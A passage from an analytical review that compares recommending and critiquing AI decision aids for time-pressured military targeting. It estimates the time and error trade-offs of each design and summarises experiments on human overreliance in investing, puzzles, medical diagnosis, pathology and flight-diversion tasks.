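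The 1998 chapter draws on interviews with naval officers who had to decide whether to fire on an unidentified contact. In one incident, an aircraft flew towards an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, at low altitude and without answering identification signals. Only its slow speed was inconsistent with an attack. The officer in charge of air defence thought of four reasons why an attacker might fly slowly and found none convincing. He held fire and warned the aircraft with the ship's fire-control radar, and it immediately identified itself as friendly. We can't tell from one incident how often reflection prevents a mistake, but here the delay seems to have done no harm.

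In the time model, more checking is worthwhile if the reduction in residual error, multiplied by the harm from an error, exceeds the harm from the delay. Going from a 20-second glance to a 90-second check takes 1.4 extra minutes in the example and removes eight faults per hundred plans. If the case is unfamiliar and the machine's fault rate doubles to 40%, the same check removes sixteen. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) also describes the quick test as a cost-benefit analysis. Cohen and Freeman are wary of such arithmetic because they found that experienced decision makers rarely think in probabilities and averages. The calculation is probably more useful for writing procedures than for an officer with a target on the screen.

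Good judgement about the available time can make room for reflection. According to Cohen and colleagues, less experienced officers stop thinking once their ship is within the official range of the enemy's weapons. More experienced ones ask at what range this enemy has fired in the past, how good the visibility is, and what the enemy must do before it can launch. They also prepare a quick response in case they are wrong. The equivalent in targeting would be to estimate the window of vulnerability carefully and have an aircraft already in position.

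The rule needs care outside the setting it came from. For a ship that may be under attack, waiting can be fatal, so acting at once is a reasonable default. If a target poses no immediate threat, an officer who waits loses only an opportunity, so there is a good case for making waiting the default. The rule also relies on the officer to notice that a case is unusual, which less experienced officers often fail to do. A recommending aid could make unusual cases harder to notice if it presents routine and puzzling targets in the same format.

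### Three ways to cut a critic's time cost

In the example, writing the plan takes 6 of the 6.9 minutes that critiquing takes, so the biggest saving comes from planning in advance. If the officer has a plan ready and needs only 1.5 minutes to adapt it, critiquing takes 2.4 minutes after the target appears. That is close to the recommending aid's time at the same residual error, provided that adapted plans are no more faulty than new ones.

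Preparing plans in advance adds staff work, and the plans fit the situation less well. If officers prepare twenty plans at 6 minutes each and use only five, each plan they use has taken 24 minutes of preparation. A plan written for an empty road may also lead an officer to overlook a bus that has since stopped there. Cohen and colleagues teach an exercise that could help during preparation: officers imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown the plan will fail, and explain why. The exercise takes only a few minutes and can reveal assumptions to recheck when the target appears.

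*Critique in parallel with the work* saves less. The critic comments while the officer is still planning, so reading overlaps with writing and the officer can correct mistakes before building on them. At best, this removes the 0.9 minutes that the example allows for reading and revision. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) gives an idea of the possible gain, although in that study people checked an AI agent's work. Checking during tasks of 8 to 16 steps, instead of only at the end, cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Most of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, where the saving was about 29%. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

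Parallel critique interrupts the officer's thinking, as does any critic that comments unasked. Putting the comments in a separate window helps, because the officer can finish a step before reading them. The critic also has to evaluate an incomplete plan, so it may flag a missing detail that the officer was about to add. If it comments on the choice of target within seconds, the officer will have had little time to form the independent view that the critiquing design was meant to protect.

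A critic can also work from *short structured input instead of written reasons*. In an online experiment on predicting house prices, Tian and colleagues asked participants to make a prediction, select the features behind it, and state their confidence. Someone might choose "high price", tick living area and overall condition, and enter 76%. The software then looked for important features the person had missed and selected features that gave little support. It asked how the person's confidence would change if they added or removed a feature, and showed its own suggestion only afterwards. An officer could tick "vehicle type" and "intercepted call" instead of writing a paragraph. If typing accounted for two of the six planning minutes and the form took half a minute, critiquing would take 5.4 minutes instead of 6.9.

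Compared with more conventional AI support, the method reduced overreliance, but participants also rejected more correct advice and found the work more mentally demanding. The experiment tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of this came from the short form, or how much time the form saved. A form also limits the critic to the reasons its designers thought of. If an officer doubts that a building is a command post because laundry is hanging outside, the form may not list that reason, and the critic then can't take it into account.

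## Experiments that time human-first work without a deadline

The worked example assumed that an officer needs six minutes to write a plan and half a minute to read the criticism. Researchers have timed comparable work in laboratory and online experiments, with tasks such as investing, word puzzles and medical self-diagnosis. None of the tasks in this section had a deadline, so people may have taken longer than they needed.

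### An investment task with both kinds of aid

The closest direct comparison is *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, in which 21 people managed a simulated portfolio using a recommending aid and a critiquing aid. They chose among 31 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) for an imaginary client, a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. The task had three rounds, set two years apart, and each round brought another 10,000 dollars and a news article about the economy. Participants built the portfolio without help in the first round, then revised it once with each aid, in random order.

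The recommending aid, RecommendAI, had a button that produced a list of funds to add or remove. The critiquing aid, ExtendAI, first required participants to write which funds they meant to buy or sell, and why. It then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, on matters such as risk, diversification and overlap between funds. Both aids ran on the language model GPT-4o. Participants could consult each aid only once, so they had good reason to give ExtendAI a full rationale at the start.

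The table shows the average minutes per round. The "everything else" row is what remains after subtracting the timed parts.

| | No aid (first round) | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole round | 18.0 | 17.5 | 8.6 |
| Writing the rationale | – | 8.4 | – |
| From the aid's output to the first trade | – | 1.75 | 2.08 |
| Everything else | – | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Funds opened for details (number) | 28.9 | 19.7 | 12.9 |

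A round with ExtendAI, the critiquing aid, took 8.9 minutes longer than a round with RecommendAI, or about twice as long. Writing the rationale took 8.4 minutes. Reading the criticism did not add to the difference, since people began trading slightly sooner after receiving criticism than after receiving a recommendation. One participant said RecommendAI's list was more work because he wanted to check every point, whereas ExtendAI's comments built on his own reasoning and needed only a "small check".

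The time to the first trade is an imperfect measure of checking, because someone might act on the most convincing recommendation straight away and check the others between trades, which would count as "everything else". Even so, the worked example seems to have allowed too little time for reading criticism. It allowed 30 seconds, a third of the 90 seconds it allowed for checking a recommendation, whereas in the investment task the criticism took 84% as long as the recommendation. At 84%, reading the criticism in the example would take about 1.3 minutes, and the whole critiquing process would take 7.7 minutes instead of 6.9.

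The experiment doesn't show how much time a critic adds for someone who would have planned alone anyway. In the first two columns, a critic appears to add no time to unaided work, but the unaided round always came first, when participants were still learning the software and had to build a portfolio from nothing. They opened nearly all of the 31 funds in that round. An unaided revision later in the session would probably have been faster.

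The doubling also depends on how much other work is timed. If both rounds had included another 20 minutes of waiting for approval, the same 8.9 minutes would have made the critiquing round 31% longer rather than twice as long. The added minutes matter more than the percentage when a target will soon disappear.

### What people gained from the extra minutes

Portfolios improved with both aids, and on most measures a little more with ExtendAI, the critic. Participants added an average of 3.0 countries after using ExtendAI and 2.3 after using RecommendAI. They also spread their money more evenly across countries, and this improvement was about twice as large with ExtendAI as with RecommendAI. RecommendAI evened out the spread across industries slightly more. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The task also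 had no objectively correct answer, so diversification is only a rough measure of quality.

Before seeing how their investments performed, 86% of participants felt confident in the decisions they had made with RecommendAI, but only 43% were satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. The researchers suggest that people may have relied too much on the recommendations, or felt less responsible for their decisions and blamed the aid for bad results. However, the researchers had invented the prices, and a sound investment can still lose money.

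ExtendAI, the critic, changed fewer decisions than RecommendAI. About 23% of the trades people made with ExtendAI had not been in their written plan, whereas 45% of the trades they made with RecommendAI came directly from its list. Participants rated ExtendAI somewhat more demanding, at 57 against 52.5 on a standard workload questionnaire. Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

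Some participants found it annoying to type a rationale, and others struggled to put a vague strategy into words. Those who were still making up their minds said they gained the most from the comments. People who already had a detailed plan tended to dismiss the criticism, and one admitted that at that stage "you just want to believe in your belief". A targeting officer might therefore do better to submit a rough draft early. This would also save time, but the draft would contain less independent judgement.

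The two aids differed in how specific their advice was, as well as in who went first. To sharpen the contrast, the researchers had instructed ExtendAI not to recommend specific funds, and one participant complained of not knowing what to do with its general comments. Participants might have acted faster on critiques that named a better fund, but an aid that gave them would also have been closer to one that makes recommendations.

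In an earlier online trial by the same team, ten people studied the funds, put together a portfolio and wrote a rationale in a median of about eight minutes, less than half the time of an ExtendAI round. The team had not yet built the trading software, so the participants had less to operate. They may also have known less about investing. When the team later recruited from the same website for the main experiment, four out of five people could not adequately answer basic questions about their experience with these funds, and the team then turned to its own contacts and mailing lists. People can evidently plan and write much faster than in the main experiment, but nobody measured how this affected the quality of their plans.

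### Support without a recommendation

A much larger experiment timed people who received help from an AI system but no answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets included misleading words that seemed to fit the theme. One group worked alone, and three groups received a recommendation, either by itself or with additional information. The fifth group used *hypothesis-driven* support, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty without being told an answer. The AI output came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time.

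People with hypothesis-driven support, which withholds the recommendation, took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, the longest of any group. This was 68% longer than the 28.9 seconds taken by people who received only a recommendation, who were the fastest. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The groups did differ in how much evidence they required before saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with *signal detection theory*, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. The calculation uses the hit rate H, the share of real themes that people reported, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of absent themes that they reported by mistake. The evidence threshold is:

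c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, where 50% becomes zero. Someone who says yes more often, rightly or wrongly, has a lower c. A separate quantity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), measures the ability to tell real themes from absent ones.

The baseline threshold was 1.16, so people were reluctant to say yes. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. With hypothesis-driven support, the threshold did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. For illustration, someone with a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 1.16 would find 25% of the real themes and report 5% of the absent ones. If an explained recommendation lowered the threshold to 0.82, that person would find 37% of the real themes but report 9% of the absent ones.

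In targeting, this would mean recognising more of the enemy's launchers but also mistaking more farm lorries for launchers. Comparing overall accuracy might not reveal this change because the two effects can cancel out. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, though a lower threshold is not always worse. It could help people who start out too cautious, if missing a real case does more harm than a false alarm, but for strikes near civilians, false alarms are the greater worry.

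Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from absent ones, but their thresholds were no more stable. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift. They tested members of the public, so it is uncertain whether trained analysts would react the same way.

Hypothesis-driven support organised evidence for participants to explore. It is not strictly a critic, because participants did not have to commit to an answer before using it and the software did not examine their answers or reasoning. The extra 20 seconds therefore include neither writing a plan nor reading criticism of it. They are closer to the extra time people take when they have to weigh the evidence themselves, which a critiquing aid also requires.

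### Reading the machine's view after deciding

Other experiments have timed only the last part of human-first work. In this minimal form of differential critiquing, participants make a choice, learn what the machine would have chosen, and then confirm or change their choice.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each of the 283 participants in the analysis judged 15 students from data such as grades and tuition debts. After participants made a first choice about a student, the software showed its own prediction, which was right 73% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted data, a bar chart or a text.

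The second decision took a median of 5.9 seconds. The mean was 13.2 seconds because a few people took several minutes. When the machine agreed with their first choice, people took about 54% as long as when it disagreed. The form of the explanation made a bigger difference. People took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. This is a good reason for a critic in a fast operation to mark the doubtful part of a plan on the screen instead of describing it in a paragraph.

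Röthlingshöfer, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, found a similar pattern with medical advice. Each of 81 participants read eight short patient descriptions and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis, which by design matched the participant's choice in half the cases. Participants took an estimated 2.6 seconds to make their final decision after the voice agreed with them and 4.7 seconds after it disagreed. The raw averages were 2.7 and 6.0 seconds.

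Röthlingshöfer and colleagues started the clock after the voice had finished and the participant had moved to the next screen, so these times exclude the time spent listening to the advice. The advice was two or three sentences long, so listening to it probably took longer than the decision that followed. An officer who has to listen to a critic during a strike would lose that time as well.

People deal with agreement faster than disagreement, so the average time depends on how often the machine disagrees. Using the estimates from the medical experiment, the average decision would take 3.0 seconds if the machine contradicted one choice in five, and about 3.7 seconds if it contradicted one in two. Both times are much shorter than the minutes people spent planning in the investment task, but the medical choices were also much simpler. A strike plan has many parts, and a criticism of one part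 may require changes to others.

Part of the speed came from participants not reading the explanations. As a test, Spillner and colleagues hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the incorrect answer. Of the participants who were shown it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. The machine's answer in that task matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to look at the explanation. If an officer and a machine make the same mistake, the officer may confirm it within seconds. An analytical critic avoids this risk because it produces no answer of its own.

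Taking longer after a disagreement did not always lead to a better decision. When the software contradicted them, participants in the student task switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the prediction to 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the software's own. People who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to switch, which fits the remarks of the investors who kept their finished plans. Spending time on planning first thus seems to make people less likely to accept the software's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

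Spillner and colleagues also showed 150 people the prediction without asking them for a first choice. Comparing total times between the two procedures would have shown how much time deciding first adds overall. The published analysis covers only the people who decided first, because it concerns what makes them change their minds.

### Critics tested for accuracy

Two experiments with fuller critics provide more evidence about errors than about time. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a program that critiqued medical technologists' work as they identified antibodies in blood, a task that blood banks perform before transfusions. One group solved four cases with the critic, and another solved them without decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed fewer cases, and the difference was far too large to put down to chance. The summary of the trial gives no time per case.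 The trial also compared the critic with no aid, so it supports using a critic but doesn't show whether a recommending aid would have done as well in less time.

The house-price experiment by Tian and colleagues did include an aid that made recommendations. It randomly assigned 402 people to work alone, with recommendations, with hypothesis-driven support, or with the critic that examined the features behind their prediction. The researchers list longer decision-making time among the critic's drawbacks, but they compare the groups on accuracy, reliance and effort, not on time per decision. The median time they report, 25 minutes, covers the whole study, including surveys and unaided tasks.

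Their accuracy results are still relevant to whether the extra time is worthwhile. When the underlying model was wrong, people with the critic gave the same wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who received the model's recommendation. When the model was right, people with the critic gave a different answer 28% of the time, compared with 20%. The model was right in 80% of the tasks, so in a hundred tasks the critic would prevent people from repeating the model's error two or three times, but lead them away from about six correct answers. This helps explain why the critic did not improve accuracy overall.

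On the same figures, the two effects would cancel out if the model were right only about 62% of the time, assuming people reacted to it in the same way. If a wrongly approved strike does much more harm than a missed opportunity, a critic could be worth using even with a model that is right 80% of the time.

### Thinking, writing and reading

Reading the critique is the shortest of the three parts of the added time, nearly all of which came before the critic had produced anything. Reading took under two minutes in the investment task, slightly less than people took to start acting on a recommendation. For simple choices, people responded within seconds of hearing or seeing the machine's advice.

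The 8.4 minutes that investors spent on the rationale include both thinking and typing, which the experiment did not time separately. If someone typed 100 words at 40 words a minute, that would take two and a half minutes and leave about six for choosing funds, comparing them and finding words for the reasons. People also opened about 50% more funds with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI, which suggests extra thinking.

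The other experiments support the view that much of the extra time and effort comes from thinking. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people took 20 seconds longer without a recommendation even though they had no rationale to write. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, participants found the critic more demanding than a recommendation even though they did not have to write their reasons. Some of that effort came from answering the critic's questions, so the result does not reflect planning alone.

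It is easier to shorten the writing than the thinking, because the main reason for letting people go first is to have them form their own view. One investor suggested entering provisional trades with a single line of reasoning for each, which is close to the short structured input that a targeting critic could use.

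## Experiments that add time pressure

Participants in the untimed experiments could take as long as they needed to plan first. Under a deadline, someone who plans first may not finish the plan, and someone who starts from the machine's output may not have time to check it.

### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company would deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. About half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

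Participants could ask a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, throughout, during the last third, or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement about a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The table shows the average scores.

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Difference |
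|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

When given 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored about twice as high as those who had to wait for it, but when given 30 minutes, people who began on their own scored higher.

The standard errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Scores with early access were therefore about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than scores with late access in the short version, and a little over 0.4 standard deviations lower in the long one. The interaction between access and available time was significant (F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001). It explains about 5% of the variation in scores after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

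The evidence for the reversal is uneven. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were both significantly better than late access, but neither was significantly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly, so the harm from early access is only a trend. The evidence of harm is firmer for memory. In the 30-minute version, people with continuous access earned 2.0 out of 7 points for recalling the documents' main ideas, compared with 3.0 for people without the chatbot. They were also worse at judging which sources to trust, with 34% of their ratings correct compared with 44%.

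### Why extra time helped some people more

Zhi and colleagues think that the chatbot's early answers acted as an anchor, a first piece of information that has too much influence on later thinking. Most people with early access asked the chatbot for summaries and clarifications rather than a decision, but even these answers may have steered them towards certain documents and ideas.

Participants' recorded behavior fits this explanation. Compared with the 10-minute groups, people who had 30 minutes and began alone made about two more arguments that had not appeared in the chatbot's answers. Among those who had the chatbot from the start, the increase was 0.3 at most. People with continuous access also consulted fewer documents while writing, an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6 for people without the chatbot. The early group had 20 minutes to work alone after losing access, the same amount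 of time the late group had before gaining it, but benefited much less from that time.

The records do not rule out the simpler explanation that people with a usable summary felt they had done enough. Under either explanation, an officer who has already seen a recommendation may not use extra time to check it more thoroughly. If so, the time model was too optimistic in assuming that each extra minute of checking finds more faults.

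### Late access is only partly like a critic

People with late access formed a view before they could use the chatbot, as they would with a critiquing aid. In the 30-minute version, they made as many arguments as people without the chatbot, but their essays were less one-sided, which is a benefit a critiquing aid should provide. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4, compared with 4.4 for people without the chatbot. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour after the chatbot became available.

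However, the chatbot did not examine anyone's draft, so participants had to think of a useful question. In the 30-minute version, those with late access most often used it to seek reassurance about arguments they had already made. Participants could also ask for a recommendation. One asked whether the city should accept the offer, received a list of pros and cons, and added several of the pros to the essay.

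The chatbot's timing also differed from a critic's. In the 10-minute version, it became available after 6 minutes and 40 seconds, whether or not the participant had a draft. In that group, 38% made little or no use of it, and participants added an average of only 0.7 arguments while they had access. A critic that read the draft unasked and pointed to one neglected document might have achieved more in the remaining 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The low score for late access is therefore a reason for caution about critiquing under time pressure, but it does not measure how well a real critic would perform.

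Early access is an equally loose match for a recommending aid, because the chatbot answered questions and did not recommend a decision. The researchers found no case in their own testing where it misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore tests the order of work with a reliable assistant, not what happens when the assistant is wrong.

### Advice before or after one's own decision

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned full marks and a correct but inferior one earned half. The AI was designed to recommend the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, each with a short explanation.

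Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer, which is a minimal form of differential critiquing. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer showed the time left in the session. The other showed a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds for reconsidering an answer. It turned red when the time was up, but people could continue working.

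Each cell in the table gives the figure without timers first, then the figure with timers. Overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice before deciding | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after deciding | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

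Without timers, whether people saw the AI's advice first or decided first made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but accepted significantly more of the AI's bad recommendations. Their accuracy was still about the same as the other group's, probably because they also accepted more of the good recommendations.

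Which order is better then depends on whether one counts successes or mistakes. At these speeds, someone who saw advice first would get through 88 puzzles an hour and earn 65 points, while someone who decided first would get through 65 puzzles and earn 50. But the faster person would also lose 23 points to mistakes, compared with 16 for the slower person. In targeting, an extra success might be a launcher destroyed and an extra mistake might be a strike on the wrong vehicle, so the success would not necessarily make up for the mistake.

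In a separate experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Here, time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance on advice shown first. But once people had worked with timers, they kept much of their speed in later blocks without them. If officers do the same, the habits they form on urgent targets could carry over to targets that can wait, such as buildings.

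### People who overrely and people who do not

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants at the midpoint of the overreliance scores. People who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the overreliers were 55% accurate when advice came first and 70% accurate when it came after their own decision. The other half were about equally accurate either way but faster with advice first. They also did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, which the overreliers did not.

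This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of people who saw a random mix of the two orders, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a force could require some officers to decide first and let others start from a recommendation. It would have to tell the two groups apart by watching officers work, perhaps in exercises with planted errors, because personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly.

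People who decide first may still disregard the advice that follows. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, who found that giving people less time to reconsider an answer usually made them rely less on the AI. An officer who receives a criticism seconds before the deadline may likewise keep the original plan, even if the criticism is correct.

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that the human-first order can be better even when people have only seconds. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. The aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. This result may differ from the one with the council essays because a screener can form a first impression of an image almost at once, whereas the essay writers had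 seven documents to read. The human-first order may therefore still help under a short deadline when a first judgement is quick to make. An experienced analyst looking at a familiar vehicle might be able to judge that quickly, but an officer building a strike plan from nothing probably could not.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff on a task from their own profession. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round and restricted what participants could do once it expired. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

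The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's:

R = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the person's final estimate. If a pathologist first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the pathologist's final estimate was 30%, R would be 0.5. The average R rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, gives nearly the same averages, 0.49 and 0.55. These apparently come from the same assessments, so they are not independent confirmation.

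Rosbach and colleagues counted a harmful change of mind when a person working alone was on the correct side of a threshold but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. These reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

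With only 19 cases on each side and no significance test, that difference could be due to chance. A difference in error size would matter a great deal when estimating civilian harm or a target's position, but it can't arise in a yes-or-no judgment such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the overreliance rates from the alien puzzles.

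The AI helped on average. Under the countdown, the typical error was 15.3 percentage points without the AI and 12.2 with it. More experienced staff relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but may also lead them to reject good advice.

Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists usually feel pressed because many cases are waiting, not because each case is timed. Someone with a heavy caseload can spend five seconds on an easy image and a minute on a hard one, which a fixed countdown does not allow. In targeting, a launcher that is about to leave imposes a countdown, while a daily quota of targets is more like a caseload. The pathology results are therefore more relevant to the launcher. Under a quota, an officer could spend less time on routine targets and more on puzzling ones, though a long queue might also lead the officer to rush them all.

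### From puzzles to targets

Two experiments used tasks that look more like targeting. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian military cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had 15 or 4 seconds per decision, with or without AI advice, which appeared after they had reviewed the situation. They attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of those where it offered a military gain but put civilians or infrastructure at risk.

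Salatino and colleagues report that neither time pressure nor AI advice significantly changed the share of attacks, though both made participants feel somewhat less responsible for their decisions. The analysis does not cover how often people followed wrong advice, so mistaken attacks and mistaken decisions not to attack could have offset each other.

In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end. Participants used the automated planner more often under pressure, although their overall approach to the problem did not change significantly. This supports the expectation that human planners short of time will ask the machine for help, but it does not show how well they checked its answers.

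Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft that did examine checking. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

### How the machine's fault rate changes the answer

Following an aid more readily helps if the aid is nearly always right. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on the aid when they were under time pressure, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result by Rice and Keller from 2009. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while under pressure they followed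 it and did at least as well as the aid alone. Some of the checking that a deadline prevents would therefore have led people to reject good advice and make worse decisions.

The effect reverses when the advice is bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant was right. Correct answers made up for the accuracy lost to time pressure, while faulty answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. In the study without time pressure, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when they were wrong.

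On those figures, the assistant would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong less than about 63% of the time. This assumes that making a right decision wrong does as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good. If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a missed target, the limit falls to about 14%.

The worked example from the time model allows a rough comparison of recommending and critiquing. In that example, an officer who checked for 90 seconds noticed half of the machine's faults. In the alien puzzles, people who saw advice first avoided 59% of the bad recommendations without timers and 41% with them, a relative drop of about 30%. The same drop would reduce the officer's detection rate from 50% to 35%. The table shows the share of plans that would still be faulty when the force acts on them.

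| Machine's fault rate | Recommending, no pressure | Recommending, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 26% |

Critiquing left 9% of plans faulty in the worked example, but time pressure also makes people's own plans worse. It raised the error rate of people who solved the alien puzzles without AI from 34% to 49%. If the officer's rate of faulty plans rose in the same proportion, from 30% to 43%, a critic that still found 70% of the faults would leave 13% of plans faulty. If the officer had prepared the plan calmly in advance and it still fitted the situation, the figure would stay at 9%.

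When the machine's fault rate is below about 14%, the benefit of relying on it therefore outweighs the loss of checking, and recommending leaves fewer errors than critiquing either a prepared or a hurried plan. Between 14% and 20%, recommending leaves fewer errors than critiquing a hurried plan but more than critiquing a prepared one. Above 20%, critiquing leaves fewer errors in both cases. These thresholds depend on the example's invented numbers and on the assumption that puzzle solvers and officers react to pressure in similar ways.

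Using a critic can also take longer than checking a recommendation, even when it leads to fewer errors. In the example, writing a plan from scratch and having it critiqued took 6.9 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a recommendation and a 90-second check. If the target will be gone in three minutes and nobody has prepared a plan, the critiqued plan will come too late. With a machine that is wrong 40% of the time, letting the target go may then be better than striking it after a hurried check.

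The relevant fault rate is the one for the kind of target at hand. An aid that is wrong in 5% of all cases could be wrong much more often about vehicles that are camouflaged or in a place its developers had no images of. Targets that appear without warning may include many such cases, so a force that knows only the average could rely most heavily on the aid for the targets it often gets wrong.

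## Simulator studies with pilots and weapons operators

Most participants in the timed experiments were volunteers working on problems outside their own jobs. In a flight or weapons simulator, the task has more parts and the situation can change while the operator is still thinking, as it would during a strike. Simulator studies with professionals are rare and mostly small because professionals are expensive to recruit. The most informative study for comparing the two designs comes from civil aviation.

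### Four versions of an aid for diverting a flight

Pilots divert to another airport when they can't land at the planned one or have to land sooner, for instance because a passenger falls ill. They weigh distance, weather, runways and fuel while the aircraft flies on. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared four versions of a tablet aid for this decision. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines took part, eight for each version. Each sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320 and handled the same three emergencies in the same order.

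All four versions had a map and a table of nearby airports, with flying time, remaining fuel, weather and runway data. The baseline version offered nothing else. The recommending version also ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. It coloured a value yellow if the airport barely met a criterion and red if the airport failed it. Pilots could open these two versions only once the emergency had begun.

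A third version gave "continuous support". Pilots could use the table during normal flight, with coloured hints about possible problems such as a wet runway. When an emergency began, the hints changed to suit it. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might be flagged as a warning after an engine failure. This version never recommended an airport. The fourth version gave hints during normal flight and recommended airports in the emergency.

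A hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, produced the rankings, but it had so many criteria that pilots would have found it hard to trace a result. Timing started when a pilot opened the aid or switched it to emergency mode and ended when the pilot named an airport, so it left out any earlier planning by the pilot.

| | Engine failure | Heart attack on board | Destination closed |
|---|---|---|---|
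| Urgency | Medium | Extreme | None |
| Top recommendation | Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice | Casablanca, the nearest airport | Hanover, which was filling up |
| Recommendations only | 85 seconds faster than baseline (p = 0.066) | No clear difference from baseline | No clear difference |
| Early hints only | 99 seconds faster than baseline (p = 0.025) | No clear difference from baseline | No clear difference |
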